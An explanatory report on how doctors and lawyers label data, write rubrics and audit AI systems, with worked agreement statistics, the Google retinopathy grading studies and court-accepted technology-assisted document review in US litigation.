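# Doctors and lawyers as labellers and checkers of AI: what their judgment adds, what it costs and how far it scales

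## What experts do for AI systems and how their work is measured

Doctors and lawyers help to build and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do medical and legal work, such as reading scans, answering patients' questions, sorting documents for lawsuits and drafting letters and court papers. Developers consult these professionals to learn what a good output looks like, and hospitals, law firms and regulators rely on them to catch bad ones. But a doctor or lawyer may need minutes for a case that software finishes in seconds, and two qualified people who look at the same case often disagree.

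Experts do three jobs for AI systems. They make the labels and marking criteria that developers use in training and testing, check whether automated graders mark as an expert would, and approve or audit individual actions of a system already in use.

### Labels and rubrics

An expert label is a qualified professional's judgment attached to a piece of data. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, or a lawyer marks an email as relevant to a lawsuit. In training, software adjusts an AI system until its outputs come close to the labels. In testing, developers run the system on cases that were not used in training and count how often its outputs match the experts' labels.

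A test needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores a system or a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that contain AI, calls it "the best available representative truth" in draft guidance of January 2025. Sometimes the best available truth is just the opinion of several doctors. In that case the FDA wants the manufacturer to report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what they saw of each case, and how far they differed. It also recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others decided. A second reader who has seen the first reader's answer can simply follow it, and their agreement then carries little information. When independent readers disagree, the developer needs a process of adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case or another expert decides.

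Labels suit questions with short answers. A chatbot's reply to a worried patient may name the right illness but give the wrong dose and omit the symptom that should send the patient to hospital. A single "good" or "bad" would record none of these details, so experts write a rubric for such replies. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, that someone uses to mark the answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say the criteria should be explicit, organised, separate from one another and open to independent checking. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply tells the patient to seek emergency care for chest pain.

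The same rubric can be used in testing and in training. In training, the marks become a reward, and the process pushes the system towards whatever increases it. A careless criterion does more damage in training than in a test, because the system learns to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues consider expert-written rubrics irreplaceable for domain knowledge but prohibitively expensive. Some developers therefore have a model draft the criteria and ask experts to correct them.

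### Checking automated graders

Marking AI models' answers can take a lot of expert time. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical AI models in Chinese, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case, so marking 11 models on 250 cases takes 82,500 separate decisions. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need 1,375 hours.

Developers increasingly give this work to a model grader, an AI model that marks the output of AI systems instead of a person. In *ClinConsensus*, the grader receives the clinical context, the answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. Other graders give a score on a scale. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of grading by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), the grader rates the safety of medical answers from 1 to 5.

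To check whether the grader can be trusted, doctors or lawyers then mark a sample of the answers themselves, ideally without seeing the grader's marks, and the developer compares the two sets. If the grader agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with one another, the developer can reasonably let it mark the rest. This applies only to answers like those in the sample, because a newer system may make kinds of mistakes that weren't in it.

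### Approving and auditing actions

Once a system is in use, experts judge its outputs in individual cases. In review before release, an expert must approve an output before it takes effect. This can stop a harmful output, but the patient or client has to wait, and the system can work only as fast as its reviewers. In retrospective review, the expert checks the output after it has taken effect. This causes no delay, but a bad decision may already have hurt someone by then.

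Some US states require expert approval by law. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in March 2026 that Texas requires doctors to review all AI-generated patient records personally, and that Illinois lets AI recommend a therapy plan only if a licensed provider signs off first. Approval can also apply to small actions, such as the prescription renewals Utah is piloting.

An expert can sign off on an AI system's output without checking it. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval without comprehension meaningless. It is discussing engineers who approve AI-written code, but the point also applies to a doctor clicking through a queue of draft notes. Reviewers can also do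 harm by overruling an output that was right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that good oversight should reduce.

### Why the work needs licensed people

The most obvious reason to use experts is their specialist knowledge. Someone without medical training can judge whether a reply is polite and clear, but probably not whether the dose it recommends is right for a patient with failing kidneys.

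A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but doctors and lawyers may never learn whether their judgments were correct. A doctor may not find out whether a diagnosis was right because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. Emergency clinicians quoted in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said that they often hear nothing unless the patient comes back. A lawyer who marks a document as irrelevant may likewise never find out that it mattered. So developers frequently have no outcome to score an AI system against and rely on expert opinion instead. But experts who rarely hear how their cases ended have little chance to correct themselves. Physicians do not always judge their own accuracy well, as *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes, and both overconfidence and needless doubt can harm patients.

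Experts also carry legal responsibility for how they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors. Its policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), reasons that because these boards regulate licensed people and have no direct authority over tools, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason, even if the patient does well, and a doctor who departs from one should record why. Under the policy, failing to apply human judgment to an AI output violates the doctor's professional duties. Lawyers have similar responsibilities to the courts and the authorities that license them.

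This scheme relies on a doctor supervising the AI's use with patients, and that is becoming less certain. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft recommendations on AI in medical practice (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group will focus particularly on tools that perform clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision".

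### Measuring agreement

Expert opinion is often treated as the correct answer, so it matters how far experts agree. Inter-rater agreement is how often two people give the same judgment when they assess the same items independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two doctors label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Each labels 90 of them safe, and their labels match on 90 of the 100.

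| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Doctor A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high. But two doctors who ignored the answers and said "safe" at random nine times out of ten would also agree on most of them. They would both say "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this part:

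kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The doctors achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The figure is low because each doctor flagged ten answers as unsafe, but they agreed on only five of them. If the aim is to find dangerous advice, 0.44 is a better measure of their agreement than 90%.

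A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa in words, and on one common scale 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies that scale to surgeons' agreement on images of broken shoulders, but states that the categories are arbitrary.

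Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both doctors had called half of the answers safe and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. For this reason, *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a study of back-pain examinations, reports the plain percentage next to kappa, and readers benefit from checking both. Neither number measures whether the doctors are right, since two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

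Kappa treats neither rater as the reference standard. When one set of judgments is the standard, as when a developer tests a model grader against doctors, researchers often report macro F1 instead, which is calculated from precision and recall. For the category "unsafe", precision is the share of the answers the grader calls unsafe that are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe answers that it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which falls closer to the lower of the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

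If doctor A's verdicts in the table are the reference standard and a model grader gives doctor B's verdicts, the grader's F1 is 0.94 on safe answers and 0.50 on unsafe ones, which average to a macro F1 of 0.72. A grader that calls every answer safe would still be right 90% of the time, but its F1 on unsafe answers would be zero, its macro F1 would be 0.47, and its kappa would be 0.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name macro F1, with results that can differ by as much as 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that precision, and therefore macro F1, also changes with how common a category is. The model grader above finds half of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags about one safe answer in eighteen. In a set of 1,000 answers of which only 10 are unsafe, it would find 5 of those and raise 55 false alarms.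 A grader that did well on a test set with many unsafe answers may do much worse on ordinary traffic, where they are rare.

### Hours of review and scalable oversight

The load on the experts follows from simple arithmetic:

hours = decisions × share reviewed × reviewers per item × minutes per review / 60

Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions a day, and experts check a tenth of them, with one expert spending three minutes on each. That takes 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 3 / 60 = 5,000 expert hours a day, or 625 people each checking for eight hours. Adding a second independent reader doubles the hours, and resolving disagreements between the two readers adds more. The cost depends on the experts' pay, which varies widely.

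An organisation can cut the load by reviewing a smaller share of decisions. This works well enough for common errors, because even a small sample will contain some, but rare errors are harder to catch. If one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, the system above makes ten dangerous decisions a day. A random tenth of its decisions will on average include one of these, and the reviewer has three minutes to notice it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise says of AI in general that limited expert checking will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. A cheaper AI judge can review far more decisions, but less accurately than the expensive check it replaces.

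Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of keeping the supervision of AI reliable as its output outgrows the time or ability of human supervisors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was mostly concerned with time, and with systems that act too often or too fast for people to judge every action. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focus on ability. They want labels, rewards and critiques that stay reliable after AI has reached roughly human-level performance, when supervisors may no longer be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about AI research, expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before difficulty does. Medicine and law are good places to test this claim, because qualified people there can still judge much of what AI produces if they have the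 time, and their employers and regulators have had to decide how much of it these experts will read.

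## Ophthalmologists grading retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, if they find it early, but otherwise the patient may go blind. Most guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with diabetes, often by photograph, which someone must then read. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, a 2016 announcement, gives the lack of specialists in many parts of the world as a reason for building software to help. Google's researchers also published unusually full accounts of how their experts labelled the images.

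Graders place each photograph on a five-point scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which fragile new vessels grow). The only sign of mild disease is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. Patients graded moderate or above need closer follow-up, so screening programmes refer them to a specialist. The programmes also refer patients with signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

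### Majority vote

For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues collected 128,175 photographs from the United States and India and paid 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade them. Each photograph received three to seven grades, and the majority decided. Workloads ranged from 20 images to 62,508, with an average of 9,774. That implies about 530,000 grades in all, or 8,800 hours if each took a minute.

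The researchers showed graders about a tenth of the images twice. When judging whether the patient needed referral, the 16 graders with enough repeats matched their own earlier answer 94.0% of the time. Agreement between different graders, measured for 26 of them, was 95.5%. Because graders agreed with themselves no more often than with each other, much of the disagreement probably came from individuals wavering over borderline images. A majority vote removes much of this inconsistency.

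For the final test, the researchers invited the most self-consistent ophthalmologists to grade new photographs. Eight graded 9,963 US images, and seven graded 1,748 French images from the public Messidor-2 collection. The graders again agreed about 95% of the time, mostly on healthy eyes. On the US images that the majority considered referable, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6%.

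The software had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.991 on the US images and 0.990 on the French ones, measured against the majority's verdicts. AUC is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Gulshan and colleagues also tested how many labels they had needed. When they retrained the software on smaller sets of images, performance levelled off at around 60,000 images. Giving each training image more grades brought no real gain. But when they used only one grade for each image set aside for measuring performance, the same software's measured performance fell by 36%. The drop came entirely from noisier grades to check it against. They concluded that extra grading effort should go to the images used for measurement.

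A majority can also be wrong. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that their software might do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

### Adjudication

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017, published in the journal Ophthalmology in 2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues measured how much a majority vote among graders misses. Three retina specialists (ophthalmologists with further training in this part of the eye) first graded every image alone. If all three grades matched, that grade stood. Otherwise, each specialist reviewed the image again, and the three discussed it, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed.

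The test set had 1,813 usable images, and by consensus 210 of them showed moderate or worse retinopathy. The table compares other grading methods with that consensus. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of those 210 images that a method flagged, and specificity is the share of the remaining images that it cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, each alone | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
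| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Three other ophthalmologists, each alone | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of those three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Google's improved software | 97.1% | 92.3% |

A simple vote of the retina specialists would have missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%), and would have graded 22 of those 25 as free of retinopathy. Yet the vote agreed with the consensus at a kappa of 0.91, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so a hospital that saw only this figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

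One retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the other ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like a lesion, and the same speck of dust can appear in many photographs. In 16%, the disagreement was about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can change the grade from mild to moderate disease. Majority voting can't correct errors like these when most of the graders make them.

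Some disagreements reflected how the specialists applied the protocol more than what the image showed. Their discussions revealed that, when judging macular oedema, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters (widths of the optic disc) of the centre of the retina, although the protocol said one. The discussions also led the three to agree on more precise boundaries between grades than the official scale provides or than they would typically use in everyday practice. The consensus therefore depends partly on rules these three people worked out together, and another panel might have set different boundaries. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as a next step.

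### A small set for tuning

The training set had grown to more than 1.6 million photographs, too many for specialists to grade. Most carried only routine grades from the screening network that supplied them. Krause and colleagues had specialists adjudicate a separate 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training set. The specialists gave about 11,200 individual grades before any discussion, 2% of the number used to develop the 2016 software. Krause and colleagues used these images for tuning, the stage at which developers compare versions of a model and choose settings such as image resolution.

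The measured benefit of higher resolution depended on which labels were used. The 2016 software shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which can reduce a microaneurysm to one pixel or less. Krause and colleagues tried higher resolutions and measured how well the software detected mild or worse retinopathy. The gain was under 1% when measured against majority votes, but AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against consensus grades. Presumably the voters had missed many of the same tiny lesions as the low-resolution software, so detecting them did little to improve a model's score against those votes.

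For moderate or worse disease, AUC against the consensus rose from 0.942 with the 2016 model to 0.986 with the final one. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a significant part in this gain. But the final model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer network design, and they built no comparison model that differed only in its tuning labels. The final model also scored 0.986 against majority votes. The evidence therefore better supports a narrower claim, that careful labels made improvements easier to see, particularly in the mildest disease, and so helped the developers choose between versions.

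### Where the lesson holds

A few carefully settled labels seem to be more useful than many quick ones for measuring a model and choosing between versions. The quick labels were still used for training, which worked because their errors were fairly scattered. A network can learn what a lesion looks like even if graders miss one now and then, because enough of the examples are correct, but it will also learn a mistake that the labels repeat every time.

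ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, had this second problem. Software extracted its labels from radiologists' written reports, so nobody had to look at the images again. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner later reviewed about 700 images from this collection and another. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the share of positive labels that were right was 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated. Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think* reports that most of the cases labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin and could require different treatment. Adding more images labelled by the same software would have repeated the error. A small set of images read by experts would have exposed it, but someone would still have had to correct the training labels.

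Google later combined the two methods. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes using a text-reading model to take labels from the reports on more than 560,000 X-rays, because labelling so many by hand was impractical. A panel also adjudicated images. In one case, the panel and the software both found air around a lung that the individual radiologists had missed.

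Adjudication can also miss errors. Experts usually discuss only the images they disagree on, so a mistake they all make goes uncorrected. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of Thailand's national screening programme, limited expert review further to save specialists' time. If the software and the local grader agreed on the grade of an image that had not gone to adjudication, the researchers kept that grade. Any error the two shared therefore counted as correct for both.

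Discussion among graders probably helps most when one of them has missed something visible in the image. It may help less when experts want different things from an answer. This matters because developers now also tune AI models that grade text to match a few physicians' scores. Gulshan and colleagues note that a disease with unambiguous signs may not need several grades per image.

### Pretraining

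Developers can also save expert time through pretraining, in which a network learns general visual features from a large set of other images before it sees the labelled ones. Gulshan and colleagues did this in 2016, starting from a network trained on everyday photographs. RETFound, released in 2023, also learned from about 900,000 unlabelled retinal photographs and 700,000 retinal scans, by filling in hidden parts of the images. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2025) puts the computing cost of RETFound's final training run at over $10,000. Thousands of hours of ophthalmologists' time would cost far more, but most of the photographs are not public.

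Retinal pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation*, Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained four pretrained models on only 250 or 500 labelled photographs, with equal numbers for each grade of retinopathy. RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images, beat two models pretrained on everyday images, but a third, SwinV2, did as well. All four performed similarly when trained on the full set. The review *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) reports that Arrieta and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.94 in 2023 with 2% of the labels in a large US collection.

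General pretraining seems to provide much of the benefit of pretraining on retinal images. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained networks to assign the five retinopathy grades, using 143,669 images. A small version of SwinV2 reached 55.6% accuracy without pretraining and 69.6% after pretraining on everyday photographs. RETFound, a retinal model eleven times larger, had the highest accuracy, at 71.2%. For macular oedema, Arellano and Orlando (2025), in *Evaluating Fundus-Specific Foundation Models for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection*, found that retinal models did not consistently beat an ordinary pretrained network.

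Some newer models can grade a photograph without further training. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compared models on ten public collections of retinal photographs. They asked medical models that handle both images and text whether a photograph showed retinopathy. These models averaged an AUC of 0.868, about the same as general image models fitted to each collection's labels. The medical models' earlier training may have included labelled images.

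On glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, the same medical models averaged only 0.656. Glaucoma may be harder to see, but the collections also define it differently. Restrepo and colleagues caution that converting their labels to a common yes-or-no question does not make the criteria equivalent. Without a shared reference standard, it is hard to tell how much of the low score is due to the models. For retinopathy in the Messidor-2 images, the benchmark still uses the grades that Krause and colleagues' specialists settled nearly a decade earlier.

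### Checking the software in use

A model that needs few labels for training still needs expert labels to show how well it works on patients. Google's software has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked its results retrospectively in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. About once a quarter they drew a random sample of images, and three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded and adjudicated each image. The samples totalled 4,537 images, one per patient, and covered less than 1% of the people screened.

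For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate cases are also referred, so every patient in the sample with severe or proliferative disease was due to see a specialist. Brant and colleagues call the process costly but recommend that all companies selling medical AI monitor their products and publish the results.

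Even this sample contained only 146 severe or proliferative cases. The software referred all of them, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019, so a 2% miss rate would mean roughly 450 people sent home without a referral. They also left out images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree. Those were probably among the hardest, so the software may be somewhat less accurate in practice than in the study.

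## Lawyers and software reviewing documents for lawsuits

Litigation lawyers were using random samples to check document-sorting software several years before Google built its retinal grader. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side requests. A document that fits the request is called responsive. One that the law protects from disclosure, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to a client, is called privileged, and its owner can withhold it. Traditionally, lawyers read and marked every document.

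Reviewing documents for lawsuits became very expensive once companies held millions of emails. When Verizon took over the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents for its antitrust investigation. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, report that 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items, working seven days a week for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, and Verizon then handed over 176,440 items.

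### Recall, precision and the elusion test

Lawyers judge a review by its recall (the share of the responsive documents that it finds) and its precision (the share of its selections that are responsive). They tend to worry more about recall, because a court can punish a party that fails to hand over evidence, while low precision mostly wastes money. But recall is hard to measure, because the missed documents are scattered among a large number of rejected ones. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents. The share of the sample that is responsive is the elusion rate.

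Suppose a review marks 10,000 of 100,000 documents as responsive and rejects the other 90,000. A senior lawyer reads 500 of the documents marked responsive and agrees on 400. Precision is therefore about 80%, which means about 8,000 of the 10,000 are responsive. The lawyer then reads 1,500 of the rejects and finds 30 responsive ones. The elusion rate is therefore about 2%, which implies about 1,800 missed documents among the 90,000.

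recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,800) = 82%

This is only an estimate. Finding 30 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 is compatible with a true elusion rate of about 1.4% to 2.8%, and that uncertainty alone puts recall anywhere from 76% to 86%. The elusion rate also means little without knowing how common responsive documents are. If 2% of a collection is responsive, a review that found none of those documents would also have an elusion rate of 2%.

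### How well lawyers agree

All these calculations treat the senior lawyer's reading as correct. Roitblat and colleagues tested how far lawyers' readings differ. About two years after the Verizon review, two teams of five experienced reviewers relabelled a random sample of 5,000 documents from it without seeing the original labels. Two software companies also classified the whole collection. The table compares each team and company with the original review. The kappa values are calculated from the counts Roitblat and colleagues published.

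| | Agreement with original | Kappa | Share of original's responsive documents also marked responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 0.16 | 48.8% |
| Team B | 72.0% | 0.15 | 53.9% |
| Software C | 83.2% | 0.25 | 45.8% |
| Software D | 83.6% | 0.29 | 52.7% |

The original reviewers marked only about 10% of documents responsive, so a program that rejected everything would have reached 90% agreement with them. The kappas are very low for both people and software. The two new teams did little better with each other, at 70.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.24. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's authors, settled their 1,487 disagreements, siding with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691.

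Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers, and so a reasonable substitute. Their test was deliberately modest. The software had to agree with the original review at least as often as a second group of people did. However, one of the software companies had used Oot's settled labels to build its classifications, so its results were not independent of human judgment.

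The choice of reference standard matters even more. Measured against the original review, Team A had 49% recall and 20% precision. When the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack measured the same work against Oot's settled labels, recall was 77% and precision was 61%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because wherever Teams A and B had agreed, their answer became the settled label. But the change is far larger than any gap between the people and the software, so Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison between them inconclusive.

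### The TREC comparison

When Grossman and Cormack published their own comparison, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), many lawyers still thought that reading every document was the most reliable method. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research group that publishes guidance on discovery, had called this belief a myth in 2007, but there was little evidence for or against it.

Grossman and Cormack analysed five entries to the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), at which research teams test search methods on shared data. One entry came from a company called H5 and four from the University of Waterloo. The organisers had supplied 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, with a mock lawsuit and seven requests for documents. H5 wrote many narrow search queries. The Waterloo team searched for and labelled about 12,500 documents and used them to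 train a spam filter it had developed. The team then read the documents that the filter ranked highest, at about three seconds each. Its four entries took 118 hours of reading in total.

For the manual review, law students labelled about 7,000 sampled documents for each of two requests, and professional reviewers did the same for three others. Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how the same people would have done on the full collection. The teams could appeal against any label in the sample, and a senior lawyer made the final decision.

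| Subject of request | Documents read by software-assisted team | Recall, assisted / manual | Precision, assisted / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 6,145 | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 12,646 | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 20,000 | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% |
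| Football and betting on it | 34,446 | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
| Average | 15,521 | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% |

The assisted teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection, or 1.9% on average. Their advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but their advantage in average recall was not statistically significant and came entirely from two of the requests.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged that 65% of the misses were plain mistakes. One reviewer, for example, had rejected an email asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues, although the request was about football. In another 31% the reviewer had misunderstood the guidelines, and only 4% were debatable. This suggests that tired or inattentive readers cause more misses than difficult law does. But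 the sample contained only documents that an assisted team had found and the senior lawyer had accepted, and Grossman and Cormack sorted the errors themselves. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) recounts that other researchers concluded relevance is inherently fuzzy.

One objection to the study is that it used two hand-picked teams out of the eleven that took part in 2009, and Cormack himself worked on one of them, the Waterloo entry. Grossman and Cormack were only trying to refute the idea that manual review is always best, and two strong systems are enough for that. But a law firm can't predict from those two systems how well an ordinary product will work with ordinary operators.

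A more serious objection to the reference standard is that the teams chose which labels to appeal, and nobody appealed on behalf of the manual reviewers. The senior lawyer who decided the appeals had also advised the teams on what counted as responsive. Grossman and Cormack reply that when a team overlooked a reviewer's mistake, the mistake counted as correct, which helped the manual reviewers. The manual reviewers also had more detailed guidelines than the teams. These are fair points, but the teams still had the advantage of choosing which labels were reconsidered. Roitblat and colleagues report that about 80% of appeals succeeded in the previous year's exercise. The comparison would have been less biased if a lawyer new to the exercise had read the whole sample without knowing who had assigned each label.

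### How technology-assisted review works

Lawyers call this kind of process technology-assisted review. In the version known as continuous active learning, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers label a first set of documents, which they find by searching or by drawing at random.
2. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, scores every unread document by how likely it is to be responsive.
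3. Lawyers read the highest-scoring documents and label them.
4. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. When the top of the ranking yields few responsive documents, the lawyers stop and sample the rest.

The lawyers still read every document they hand over, but they never open most of the irrelevant ones. In another version, they label a fixed sample of perhaps 2,000 documents and the classifier labels the rest.

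The classifier can only learn the standard used to label its training documents. OrcaTec (2012), the software company where Roitblat worked, recommended that the person who knows the case best should both label those documents and check the results. Several reviewers with their own ideas of relevance would get poor results even with accurate software. Few of Verizon's 225 lawyers can have known much about the company's business or legal strategy when they started.

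### Acceptance by the courts

US federal rules require a lawyer to certify that a disclosure is complete to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry". The rules also limit the burden of disclosure to what the case is worth, so software didn't have to be perfect to be acceptable.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck became the first federal judge to approve technology-assisted review. Relying on published studies, he concluded that it "appears to be better than the available alternatives" in appropriate cases. In a passage that Grossman and Cormack reproduce in *Selected Court Citations*, he wrote that the aim is higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. He cited their 2011 article, which he had commented on in draft.

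*Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) went further. According to *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), it held that a party needs no permission to use the method, and that courts should not hold the method to a higher standard than manual review or keyword search. Later decisions generally let the party producing the documents choose its own method, provided the process is reasonable. Recall of 70% to 75% is widely considered acceptable. That would be too low for a doctor identifying serious cases, but lawyers had never done much better by reading every document.

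### Generative AI as the reviewer

Since about 2024, lawyers have also been able to write a prompt in ordinary language, much like the instructions they would give junior reviewers. A large language model then reads each document, scores its relevance, and gives a reason with quotations from the text. This method doesn't require lawyers to label thousands of examples first, but someone still has to check the results.

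Keeling and colleagues work at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in this field. They tested a commercial tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on documents from a closed regulatory investigation. After refining the prompt on two batches of 50 documents, they ran the tool on 1,600 emails and attachments. To set the reference standard, two lawyers who had led the original review read all 1,600 again and found 559 responsive. The tool had 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Counting documents it scored as borderline as responsive too raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%.

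The tool did much worse when the answer wasn't in the text. It had no access to documents' dates, so its precision was 18% on an issue limited to 2023. Ticks in checklists disappeared when software extracted the text. The researchers gave up on one set of specialised workpapers after trying a sample of 50. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well do better, particularly if they are given page images and dates.

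In June 2026, Redgrave published a harder test on 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. A document counted as responsive only if it bore on compliance with drug-marketing and controlled-substance rules. One expert read a random 1,000 documents and marked 73 responsive. Measured against those labels, the generative tool had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision. A team of 24 reviewers using older active-learning software had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. The analyst Neil Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI process took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

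*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data and argues that these recall figures aren't comparable. In the team's process, the older software had to rank a document highly and a junior reviewer then had to approve it, but nobody had to approve the generative tool's choices. If junior reviewers must approve both tools' choices, recall is 64% with the older software and 59.5% with the generative tool. Without that approval step for either tool, recall is 97% and 88%, respectively.

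That second comparison is unfair in the other direction. To reach 97%, the older process would have handed over all 34,409 documents it had ranked high enough for review, more than three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that this would probably be disproportionate. Their better evidence is that a classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels roughly matched the generative tool. They developed the classifier's method, so they have a stake in it, as Redgrave has in its own services.

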